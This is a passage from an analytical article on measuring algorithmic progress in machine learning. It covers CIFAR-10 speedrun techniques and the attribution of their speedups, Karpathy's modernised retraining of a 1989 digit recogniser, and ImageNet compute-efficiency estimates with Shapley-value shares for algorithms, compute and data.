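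| Lookahead | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Multi-crop evaluation | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating flip | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compilation | 9.9 | 3.29 |

In every row before compilation is introduced, an epoch takes about 0.4 seconds. Nearly all the time saved across those rows therefore comes from training for fewer epochs, and the operation count falls in about the same proportion as the time.

Patch whitening shortens training the most. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network's inputs are strongly correlated, which slows gradient descent. The first layer looks at patches of 2 × 2 pixels, or 12 colour values. Before training, the program calculates 12 filters whose outputs are uncorrelated and vary equally across the training images. It also adds the negative of each filter, because the next step in the network suppresses negative values and would otherwise lose information. The filters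 stay fixed during training.

In airbench94, identity initialization sets the starting weights of the later layers so that part of each one copies its input unchanged. Layers with only random weights would scramble the image, but with this change a clear version reaches the end of the network from the first training step.

Batch normalization rescales each channel and then adds a learned constant, called a bias. For faster bias learning, Jordan multiplies the step size for these biases by 64.

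Lookahead keeps a second copy of the weights. Every five steps, it moves the copy part of the way towards the current weights and continues training from the copy. Early in the run the copy moves almost the whole way, so the method has little effect. By the end it moves only about 23% of the way, which averages out the noise of individual steps.

The test-time augmentation is multi-crop evaluation. The baseline averages the network's predictions for each test image and its mirror image. Jordan adds two versions shifted by one pixel, along with their mirror images, and gives each of these four half the weight of each unshifted one. This raises accuracy without changing what the network learns, so training can stop 1.2 epochs earlier.

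Jordan invented alternating flip. Standard augmentation mirrors each training image with a probability of one half in every epoch, so half of the images appear the same way round in two successive epochs. Alternating flip mirrors a random half in the first epoch and then switches every image in each later epoch, so any two successive epochs show both versions of all 50,000 images. With test-time augmentation, the benefit grows with the length of the run, from the equivalent of a 5% speed-up over 10 epochs to 21% over 20 epochs and 36% over 40 epochs.

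### Why percentage credit depends on the order

Jordan tested how the techniques interact by adding each one to the whitened baseline and, separately, removing each one from the finished program. Adding identity initialization to the baseline cut training from 21 epochs to 18, and removing it from the finished program raised training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. Every other technique tested, except multi-crop evaluation, also saved about as many epochs in the baseline as in the finished program. Jordan found this surprising because the baseline trains for more than twice as long as the finished program.

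A technique that saves a fixed number of epochs saves a larger percentage when it is added later, because the run is already shorter. Identity initialization saves three epochs, which is 14% of 21 but 23% of 12.8, so it is credited with a larger speedup if it comes last. The table below shows the size of this effect for the five techniques that Jordan added after whitening. It assumes that each technique saves the same number of epochs in any position, which is only roughly true, and least true for multi-crop evaluation.

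| Technique | Epochs saved | Speed-up if added first | Speed-up if added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity initialization | 3.0 | 1.17× | 1.30× |
| Faster bias learning | 4.5 | 1.27× | 1.45× |
| Lookahead | 1.5 | 1.08× | 1.15× |
| Multi-crop evaluation | 1.2 | 1.06× | 1.12× |
| Alternating flip | 0.9 | 1.04× | 1.09× |
| Product of the five | | 1.8× | 2.7× |

Together, the five techniques reduced training from 21 epochs to 9.9, a factor of 2.1. Multiplying the speed-ups from adding each technique alone to the older recipe underestimates this at 1.8, while multiplying the speed-ups measured by removing each one from the final recipe overestimates it at 2.7. Multiplying the gains reported for individual techniques can therefore misestimate algorithmic progress, because each technique's share of the measured total depends partly on the order in which the techniques are added.

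Jordan's order also differs from the historical one. Whitening and faster bias learning came from Page, and identity initialization and Lookahead came from tysam-code's program. Between tysam-code's 6.3 seconds and Jordan's 3.29, multi-crop evaluation and alternating flip together account for a factor of 1.20, and compilation accounts for 1.16. The remaining factor of about 1.37 comes from other changes, such as a narrower third block of layers and simpler versions of the inherited techniques.

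Developers can also be wrong about what made a program faster. When tysam-code released a version that trained in 7.7 seconds, they credited part of the gain in the release notes to a method like Lookahead. It later turned out that a bug had prevented the method from changing the network at all, although the reported time was correct. The next release followed 25 to 30 hours of manual tuning, and the gains from that would be hard to assign to any technique.

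### Muon

Muon changes how the training program turns gradients into weight updates. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running sum of recent gradients and shifts the weights in proportion to it. For a convolutional layer this sum is a matrix G with one row per filter. Like any matrix, it can be written as

G = USVᵀ,

where U and V contain directions and S contains the size of the update along each of them, called the singular values. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the layer learns quickly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Muon keeps the directions and makes all the singular values roughly equal to one.

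Calculating U, S and V exactly would be slow. The script instead scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds one, and then applies this formula three times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X.

Each application replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, then 0.71, while one of 0.5 becomes 1.19, then 0.90, then 0.82. After three applications, two values that differed by a factor of five are within 20% of each other. According to comments in the script, the remaining unevenness doesn't hurt performance.

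The Muon version trains for 8 epochs instead of 9.9, and its operation count falls in the same proportion, from 3.6 × 10¹⁴ to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. That count appears to leave out Muon's own arithmetic, which would add less than half a per cent. For this network, that arithmetic takes about 6 × 10⁹ FLOPs per update, or 1.3 × 10¹² over the 200 updates in a run.

Besides adopting Muon, the new script processes 2,000 images per update instead of 1,024, drops Lookahead, and starts at the full step size instead of building up to it. Comparing the two programs therefore measures the combined effect of these changes rather than that of Muon alone.

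### Faster learning and faster execution

Compilation is the clearest example of a speedup unrelated to learning. It cuts training time by 14% without changing the FLOP count or, apart from rounding errors, the distribution of trained networks.

Some changes, such as smaller batches, reduce FLOPs without making training faster. Jordan found that using smaller filters in some layers of the 96% program and training for 45 epochs instead of 40 reduces FLOPs by almost 20% but saves no time on an A100. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* includes a program for 93% accuracy that uses about a quarter of the FLOPs of the 94% program but takes only about 40% less time. A contest scored in FLOPs would have produced different winning recipes, so the FLOP counts of speedrun records probably understate how far FLOPs could be reduced.

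The mismatch arises partly because some steps take time but involve little arithmetic. In one version of tysam-code's program, max-pooling took almost as long as all the convolutions combined.

Some changes affect both learning and execution. The largest single step in tysam-code's records, from 18.1 to 12.3 seconds, followed an analysis of where the GPU spent its time. About 5.25 seconds of the saving came from replacing one form of batch normalization with a simpler one that the GPU runs much faster. But the older form had added useful noise to training, so tysam-code had to retune other settings to make up for the missing noise.

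A program's time can improve without any change to its code. Jordan's paper gives 3.29 seconds for the compiled version of airbench94, and *CIFAR-10 Airbench* later lists the same script at 3.09 seconds, probably because it ran on a newer version of PyTorch, the software library it uses. The Muon version's time of 2.59 seconds is 21% lower than the original timing but only 16% lower than the later one. On a multiplicative scale, the old program's own speedup accounts for about a quarter of the apparent gain between the two records.

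Differences in how runs are timed can be larger than the improvement that sets a record. Hiverge's program took 2.16 seconds under one of Fulcrum's timing set-ups and 1.98 seconds under another that matched the published figures. That gap of 8% to 9% exceeds the 7.6% by which Fulcrum's result beat Hiverge's. Fulcrum could still show that its program was faster because it ran each program 200 times under the same conditions. When records come from different groups, timing differences could account for an apparent improvement unless someone reruns the old program alongside the new one.

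### Converting V100 seconds to A100 seconds

Comparisons across chip generations are even less certain. Jordan converts V100 seconds to A100 seconds by dividing by 2.5, which turns Page's 26 seconds into 10.4. The divisor matches the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the A100 and 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the V100, so the conversion is right only if the program reaches the same fraction of peak speed on both chips.

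Other evidence suggests quite different divisors. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* puts Page's program at 8 A100-seconds or more, which allows a divisor of up to 3.25. But tysam-code's first version, a close reproduction of Page's method, took 18.1 seconds on an A100, which implies a divisor of only 1.4. Inefficiencies in the rewrite may partly explain that low figure. The hardware also gives reason to expect a divisor below 2.5, because memory bandwidth often limits the speed of a small network, and Nvidia rates the 40-gigabyte A100's bandwidth at only 1.7 times the V100's. With a divisor of 1.7, Page's program would take about 15 seconds.

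airbench94 at 3.29 seconds is therefore 2.4 times as fast as Page's program if Page's takes 8 seconds on an A100, 3.2 times as fast if it takes 10.4, and 5.5 times as fast if it takes 18.1. The uncertainty in the conversion is larger than the gain from any technique in airbench94 except, perhaps, whitening. Running Page's original code on an A100 would remove most of it.

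## A 1989 digit recogniser retrained with the methods of 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network of LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) on modern hardware. Their paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, may describe the first practical use of a neural network trained end to end by gradient descent. Karpathy first reproduced the old result and then replaced parts of the training recipe with modern ones, as he describes in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), an invited post on the ICLR Blog Track. He said in a 2025 interview, *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast*, that he had wanted to know how much of the progress since 1989 came from algorithms, how much from data, and how much from compute and systems.

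### The network and its stand-in data

The network passes a 16 × 16 greyscale image through two convolutional layers, a layer of 30 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. It has about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and needs about 64,000 multiply-adds per image. The training set had 7,291 digits from zip codes on US mail, and the test set had 2,007. Training for 23 epochs took about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, roughly 5,600 times fewer than airbench94.

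| | 1989 original | Karpathy's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.14% | 0.62% |
| Test error | 5.0% | 4.09% |
| Training time | 3 days on a Sun-4/260 workstation | 90 seconds on a MacBook Air |

The 3,000-fold speed-up comes from hardware and software, since the number of passes through the network didn't change. An A100 was slower than the laptop because the program updates the weights after every image, which leaves most of a large chip idle.

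Karpathy had to guess at some details. The formula for the initial weights looks garbled in the surviving copy of the 1989 paper, and LeCun and his colleagues chose not to describe the connections between the two convolutional layers. Karpathy also used plain gradient descent instead of their approximate second-order method. They didn't believe their method made learning much faster.

The larger difference is in the data. Karpathy drew 7,291 training and 2,007 test images from MNIST and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels because he believed the original digits were lost. But Stanford University hosts a public file of zip-code digits, supplied by AT&T's researchers, with the same split. The file may not match the network's original input, because its slanted digits had already been straightened, according to Florida State University's description.

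The zip-code digits are probably harder than the MNIST ones. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at the same laboratory, reports that automatic segmentation had mangled about 2% of the zip-code test digits, for instance by cutting a 7 down to a vertical stroke that looked like a mislabelled 1. Two people who tried the test set averaged 2.5% errors. An error rate well below 2% on MNIST digits therefore can't be compared with the 5.0% of 1989. Karpathy's before-and-after comparison is still fair, because both recipes used the same MNIST sample, but his changes would probably remove a smaller share of the errors on real zip codes.

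### The changes and their effects

Karpathy kept each change when he added the next.

| Recipe | Epochs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of 1989 | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| Shifted training images | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% |

The 1989 recipe trained the network to output +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine, with the mean squared distance from those targets as the loss. Each output passed through the tanh function, which flattens out as it approaches ±1, so an output stuck at the wrong end gets very little gradient to correct it. Karpathy removed the tanh from the outputs and replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy. The network then fitted every training image, but its test error rose slightly because it was memorizing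 the training set.

AdamW gives each weight its own step size, based on the recent size of that weight's gradients. It also shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which discourages memorization. Both effects may have contributed to the fall to 3.59%.

The largest fall in error came from randomly shifting the training images by up to one pixel horizontally or vertically. Karpathy added dropout last. It sets a random quarter of the values entering the 30-unit layer to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Tanh's outputs range from -1 to 1, so a zero doesn't mean "off", and Karpathy therefore also replaced tanh throughout with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. That swap had made little difference in the original network, and he credits most of the final gain to dropout.

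Altogether, the number of misread digits fell by 61%, from 82 to 32. The finished network has the same layers and number of weights as before, and dropout is switched off after training, so reading a digit takes the same amount of computation. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks adapted from the post, also stresses that inference time does not change.

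The total improvement is much more certain than the individual steps. With 2,007 test images, an error rate near 4% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, or nine digits. The number of misread digits rose by six after the first change, and the fall from 82 to 72 was ten, so either could be chance. The total drop of 50 errors is far larger than the standard error. LeCun and colleagues were uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty of their own zip-code test set once their error rates neared 3%. Karpathy also seems to have judged each change by its test score, which would inflate the measured gain, but the inflation should be small next to 2.5 points.

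### Training length was not fixed

The final recipe trains for 80 epochs, 3.5 times as many as the reproduction's 23, and uses about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. Karpathy puts the increase at almost fourfold and estimates that the 1989 training run would have grown from three days to almost twelve. AdamW adds to this. If it updates after every image, as the old program did, it performs perhaps a dozen operations on each of the 9,760 weights, which in total is about a third as many operations as the forward and backward passes.

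The experiment holds the data and inference compute constant, but not the training compute. At 23 epochs, modern methods removed only 10 of the 82 errors. Another 40 disappeared in the two steps that also lengthened training.

Removing those 40 errors took both the new methods and the longer training. Karpathy found that training with the original recipe for longer did not help much, as one would expect of a network that already made almost no mistakes on its training images. Shifted images and dropout make the training set harder to memorize, so the network keeps learning something useful in further epochs.

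Karpathy doesn't report the final recipe's error after only 23 epochs, which is needed to judge how much of the improvement depended on extra compute. If the error was already close to 1.6%, the extra training was unnecessary and nearly all of the gain came from the recipe. If it was 3%, more than half of the gain depended on a training budget that the 1989 recipe could not have used. Even then, counting the gain from longer training before changing the recipe would attribute almost nothing to compute, because the 1989 recipe improves so little with more epochs.

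Better recipes for larger networks also involve longer training. The recipe in PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* avoids architecture-specific tricks and runs for 600 epochs, compared with the 90 long customary for such image networks.

### More data and larger networks

Because MNIST is larger than the 1989 dataset, Karpathy could also test the effect of more data. He enlarged the training set from 7,291 to 50,000 images and trained with both the old recipe and the new one.

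| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| 2022 recipe | 1.59% | 1.25% |

More data removed a third of the errors under the old recipe and about a fifth under the new one, though the latter reduction was only seven misread digits and could be chance. Adding the data before changing the recipe accounts for 1.35 points of the total 2.84-point fall in the error rate, while adding it afterwards accounts for only 0.34. The benefits of the data and the recipe overlap because shifting the training images partly substitutes for collecting more of them.

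The data test also used more compute. The old recipe ran for 100 epochs on the larger set, which meant five million image presentations, 30 times as many as in the reproduction. As Karpathy notes, more data is an effective way to improve the 1989 system without adding compute at inference. But at the speed of the Sun workstation, that training run would have taken about three months, and the labels would also have cost money.

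He did not train a larger network, though he expected that further gains would require one and that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. The only other architecture he tested, a tiny vision transformer with roughly as many weights and operations as the convolutional network, did worse.

The original laboratory did train larger networks, on 60,000 MNIST digits. LeCun and colleagues reported these results in 1995:

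| Network | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Training days on a Sparc 10 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 1.7% |
| LeNet 4 | 17,000 | 260,000 | 14 | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5 | 60,000 | 340,000 | 20 | 0.9% |

LeNet 4 had about a third less error than LeNet 1 but took nearly five times as long to train. Part of the gain may come from sharper images, since the digits were shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels for LeNet 1 but were 20 × 20 for LeNet 4. LeNet 5 also trained on distorted copies of the digits, so its result reflects both its size and the augmentation. The researchers added that five years earlier, a network as complex as LeNet 5 would have needed several months of training and more data than they had. These figures support Karpathy's expectation, but only for a larger network with a larger dataset. With 7,291 images, a bigger network might have memorized them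 sooner.

### From an error rate to a compute multiplier

Karpathy kept the network fixed and cut its errors by 61%. Converting that into a multiple of compute requires knowing how the error of at least one training recipe falls as its compute budget grows. Hernandez and Brown didn't need this because they fixed the accuracy and counted the operations required to reach it, which gives a compute-equivalent gain directly.

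Two further sets of runs would each supply a multiplier. One would shorten the 2022 recipe until it matched the old 4.09%. If that took 5 epochs and the 1989 recipe needed all 23, the gain at that target would be about 4.6. The 1989 recipe would need shortening too, because it may reach 4.09% well before its last epoch. The other set would use larger networks and longer training to bring the 1989 recipe to 1.59% on the same 7,291 images. Dividing the compute this took by the 2022 recipe's 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs would give the gain at the harder target. With so few images, the 1989 recipe might never reach 1.59%. Both sets would need repeated runs and fresh tuning at each size.

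Scaling up the old recipe would also show how much larger an old-style network has to be to match the new one. That would give a second multiplier, for the computation needed to read each digit, which Karpathy chose to hold constant.

In his data test, the 1989 recipe with 50,000 images used nearly nine times as much compute as the 2022 recipe did with 7,291, but its error rate was still higher (2.74% against 1.59%). This suggests that the compute-equivalent gain from the newer training methods is at least 8.5 for this network and these settings, not counting AdamW's own arithmetic.

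The 1995 figures give a reason for caution about that bound. LeNet 1 also used 16 × 16 images, with no dropout, AdamW or distorted copies, yet it reached 1.7% error, a point better than Karpathy's old recipe when given more data. LeNet 1 had a somewhat different architecture, 50% more operations per image and 10,000 more training images, and it was tested on different digits. Still, the gap suggests that the methods of the time could do better than Karpathy's version of the old recipe. A stronger baseline would shrink the bound, and perhaps the 61% as well.

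Keeping the network fixed also hides some algorithmic progress. Karpathy notes that residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, and normalization layers matter mostly in much larger models. An experiment with 9,760 weights shows almost none of their benefit, whereas the architecture was allowed to change in the CIFAR-10 comparison between 2011 and 2024. This weakens Karpathy's closing forecast. If the same lessons hold for the next 33 years, he expects a visitor from 2055 to halve the error of a 2022 model by changing details of the model and its training, and to need far more compute for any further improvement. The halving comes from one very small network, where the methods that matter at larger sizes had little chance to contribute.

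### Choosing methods with hindsight

Karpathy picked his changes knowing what had worked, so he didn't have to try the hundreds of other proposals from the same 33 years that had dropped out of use. Adam dates from 2014 and dropout from 2012, and each was introduced in a paper that included tests on MNIST, the source of his stand-in digits. The experiment therefore measures how much the knowledge of 2022 helps on a 1989 problem. It can't show how quickly researchers in 1989 could have improved their network by thinking harder, or how much effort the search for those methods took.

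Some of that knowledge already existed in 1989. Karpathy wondered whether augmentation was a more recent invention, since he didn't see it in the 1989 paper. But in another report of the same year, LeCun had turned 120 hand-drawn digits into 480 images by placing each at four horizontal positions. He used the copies to build a small dataset for both training and testing, rather than to vary the images between epochs. Even so, the idea behind Karpathy's most effective change was available to the group. They may have lacked the time to use it, because 60 epochs on their workstation would have taken about eight days.

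Hindsight may also have led Karpathy to stop early. He tried a few more ideas, such as weight normalization, without much success, and concluded that he was running out of easy ones. A longer search by someone with the same knowledge might have reduced the error by more than 61%.

The five recipes in his sequence total 209 epochs, which would take about a quarter of an hour on the laptop at the speed of his first run. At the 1989 speed they would have taken 27 days, even for a researcher who already knew which changes to make.

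## ImageNet: the compute needed to match AlexNet, and a statistical alternative

Unlike Karpathy, Hernandez and Brown measured a saving in compute directly, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, as their target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the same kind of saving from published results, without training any networks. Both studies used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 16 months, while Erdil and Besiroglu found that it halved every nine months.

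### Retraining later networks to match AlexNet

The 2012 network was AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown trained an open-source version for 90 epochs on the standard 1.28 million training images. Its top-5 accuracy was 79.1%, meaning its five most likely guesses included the correct class for that share of the test images. They then trained 14 later networks on the same images and noted how many epochs each took to match that score. They got the figures for a fifteenth, EfficientNet-b0, from its designers.

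The table shows the networks that set a new record for the least compute. The dates come from OpenAI's summary of the study.

| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOPs per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
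| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needed 4 epochs instead of 90 and about half as many operations per image. That is about five and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density roughly every two years, would have made the same training run 11 times cheaper over that period.

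Savings in operations per image and in training epochs varied independently. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only a small fraction of the epochs. The ShuffleNets saved mostly on operations per image. The total saving is the product of the two factors, so this split doesn't depend on the order in which they are applied.

The operation counts are 2.7 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet and 6.0 × 10¹⁵ for EfficientNet-b0. Hernandez and Brown seem to have counted a multiply-add as one operation, since Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, nearly twice as much. This doesn't affect the factor of 44.

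### How far the factor of 44 depends on the set-up

Hernandez and Brown report in a footnote that AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, close to its final level, after 62 of its 90 training epochs. If its designers had stopped training there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The doubling time is less sensitive than the total gain and would have lengthened by less than two months.

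The step-size schedule had a larger effect. AlexNet's original schedule cut the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. With abrupt cuts like these, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore kept the original schedule for AlexNet but lowered the step size smoothly for every other network. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. If GoogLeNet had needed 31 epochs instead of 8, its gain over AlexNet would have been a factor of 1.1 instead of 4.3.

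EfficientNet-b0's designers also tuned it somewhat for the early target by shortening the warm-up, the initial period in which the step size increases, from five epochs to one. With the usual warm-up, the step size would still have been increasing at epoch 4.

Part of the gain comes from choosing a network of the right size. ResNet-50 needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown reduced this by another factor of 2.1 by making the network shallower and narrower and using smaller images. They credit the rest of the 44-fold reduction mainly to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser layers and automated architecture search, but they ran few experiments to separate the effects of these changes. The 44-fold figure excludes the compute spent on the architecture search that produced EfficientNet.

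Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think that 44 is too low. Researchers designed the later networks for high final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly, and more tuning for that target could only have increased the gain. The open-source AlexNet also started from better initial weights than the original. Most importantly, the comparison starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the compute that earlier methods would have needed to match it, if they could have matched it at all.

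Other tasks gave faster rates, though from only two models each. In English-to-French translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. OpenAI's table lists the older system as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, so part of the reduction may come from using one network instead of several.

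### A scaling law with a term for the year

To estimate the compute needed for training runs that are too expensive to perform, Hernandez and Brown suggested fitting scaling laws, equations for how performance changes with compute and data. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one to more than a hundred published ImageNet models and added terms for publication year. They took at most three models from each paper and left out reimplementations and models that involved automated architecture search.

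They predict top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. Apart from random noise, the equation is

P = σ(C) × σ(D),

where

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute),

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. C is the effective compute budget and D is the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the equation multiplies the two σ terms, accuracy can't exceed either of them, and a shortage of data limits how much extra compute can raise it.

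Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the number of images in multiples of 1.28 million, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | AlexNet's effective compute | 0.889 |
| α_year | Yearly improvement in the use of compute | 0.159 |
| α_compute | Benefit of more compute | 0.154 |
| β₁ | AlexNet's effective data | 1.783 |
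| β_year | Yearly improvement in the use of data | 0.019 |
| β_data | Benefit of more images | 0.063 |

For AlexNet, the equation gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. Its actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%.

In the fitted equation, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107. A year of progress is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of their dataset and obtained a mean doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

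At the central estimate, the compute needed falls 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 10-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time corresponds to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, the nine-month rate compounds to a factor of about 670 instead of 44. But Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, points out that 16 months lies within the newer study's interval, so the two results are statistically compatible.

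The equation treats every model published in the same year as having equally good algorithms. It also assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu say they assumed a constant rate because their dataset was too small to estimate a separate rate for each year, and that it shouldn't be read as a finding.

### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu's main objection to the earlier study is that its measured rate of progress depends on the target accuracy, and that algorithms appear more important at harder targets.

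In an extreme case from Hernandez and Brown's data, VGG-11, a 2014 network, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach 79.1%. But it went on to reach 86.8%, which AlexNet never did.

OpenAI's researchers had the same worry and tested a second target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They reported that EfficientNet-b1 reached it with 10 times less compute, which corresponds to a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for the AlexNet target. However, their table lists the two training runs at 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (a unit of total compute), which differ by a factor of 23, although the table gives the factor as 10. Over the period between the listed dates, a factor of 23 would mean a doubling every 12 months, so the agreement between the two targets is less secure than it looks.

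Erdil and Besiroglu give the following halving times for different targets.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

Their pace varies tenfold, almost entirely because of the last row, where compute requirements would halve every 20 days. Between 60% and 84%, the pace varies by a factor of only 1.4.

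The fitted equation explains the sudden jump. Accuracy can't exceed σ(D) at any compute budget. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, that ceiling is 85.6% in 2012 and rises to 87.4% in 2020 because β_year is slightly positive. The required compute becomes very large near the ceiling, so even a small rise in the ceiling reduces it greatly. Applying the coefficients to 2020 reproduces the first four rows to within half a month.

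The tenfold figure therefore depends on β_year, which Erdil and Besiroglu could not distinguish from zero. If β_year were zero, the equation would give the same halving time at every target below the ceiling and no finite answer above it. Their general objection still holds, as VGG-11 shows, but the table is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

The choice of target accuracy also explains little of the gap between the 16-month and nine-month halving times. Erdil and Besiroglu say that AlexNet's low accuracy made the earlier estimate too slow, but their own equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level. That is less than half the 16 months Hernandez and Brown measured there.

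Their other explanation is that published results benefit from better software libraries, whereas Hernandez and Brown ran every network on modern ones. But faster libraries don't change the number of operations, so they would affect only those models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from GPU time and an assumed utilization.

Training recipes may account for more of the gap. Hernandez and Brown used almost the same recipe for every network, so they mainly measured progress in architecture, whereas published scores also reflect better recipes. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes refinements, mostly to training, that raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy from 75.3% to 79.29% and barely changed the amount of compute the network uses. By Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, getting the same rise from compute alone would take about 20 times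 as much compute. That is more than the roughly 15-fold gap between 44 and 670, although the estimate relies on the same uncertain coefficients.

This also makes published scores noisy. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) found that papers reported accuracies for ResNet-50 ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%. Using the same recipe for every architecture doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best recipe differs between architectures.

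### Dividing the accuracy gain into shares

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the rise in accuracy came from each of algorithms, compute and data. These factors interact, so dividing the credit among them requires a rule.

Their equation can illustrate the problem with two factors. ViT-H/14, an image transformer published in 2020, took 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. That is about 8,500 times AlexNet's compute. With the number of images held at 1.28 million, the equation predicts these accuracies:

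| | Methods of 2012 | Methods of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's compute | 60.7% | 78.4% |
| ViT-H/14's compute | 77.7% | 85.0% |

The total gain is 24.3 points. Changing the methods first adds 17.7 points, and the extra compute then adds 6.6. Increasing the compute first adds 17.0 points, and the better methods then add 7.3. The share credited to algorithms is therefore 73% if the methods change first and 30% if they change second. Whichever factor changes second adds less because accuracy is already closer to its ceiling.

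The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. This gives algorithms (17.7 + 7.3)/2 = 12.5 points (51%) and compute (6.6 + 17.0)/2 = 11.8 points (49%). The shares always add up to the total, and two factors with identical effects get equal credit. If the effects were additive, every order would give the same answer.

With three factors there are six orders. ViT-H/14 trained on about 300 million images, and including that increase gives 45% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 11% for data. Erdil and Besiroglu's published shares for this pair are almost the same:

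| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Epoch AI's summary attributes roughly 45% of the gains to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The algorithmic share is largest between early models and smallest between later ones. Most of it comes from using compute better, and less than a quarter from using data better. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points changes the shares very little.

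The algorithmic share for AlexNet and ResNet-50 is the effect that the fitted equation predicts for the years between them, not the measured effect of particular inventions. It would be the same for any other network published at the same time as ResNet-50 with the same compute and data. In the two-factor example, extra compute alone delivers 17.0 of the 24.3 points, or 70%, so only 30% of the gain would have disappeared without better algorithms, even though their share is 51%. Better algorithms alone deliver 73% of the gain, which matters for arguments about pausing the growth of training compute.

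### Compute and algorithms rose together

The nine-month estimate requires separating the effect of the year from that of compute, but later models usually had better methods and used more compute. Suppose every model in a given year used the same amount of compute, and this amount tripled annually. C would then rise each year by α_year + 1.10 × α_compute, since ln 3 is about 1.10. We could estimate that sum from published accuracies, but not its two parts, so all three pairs of coefficients below would fit the data equally well.

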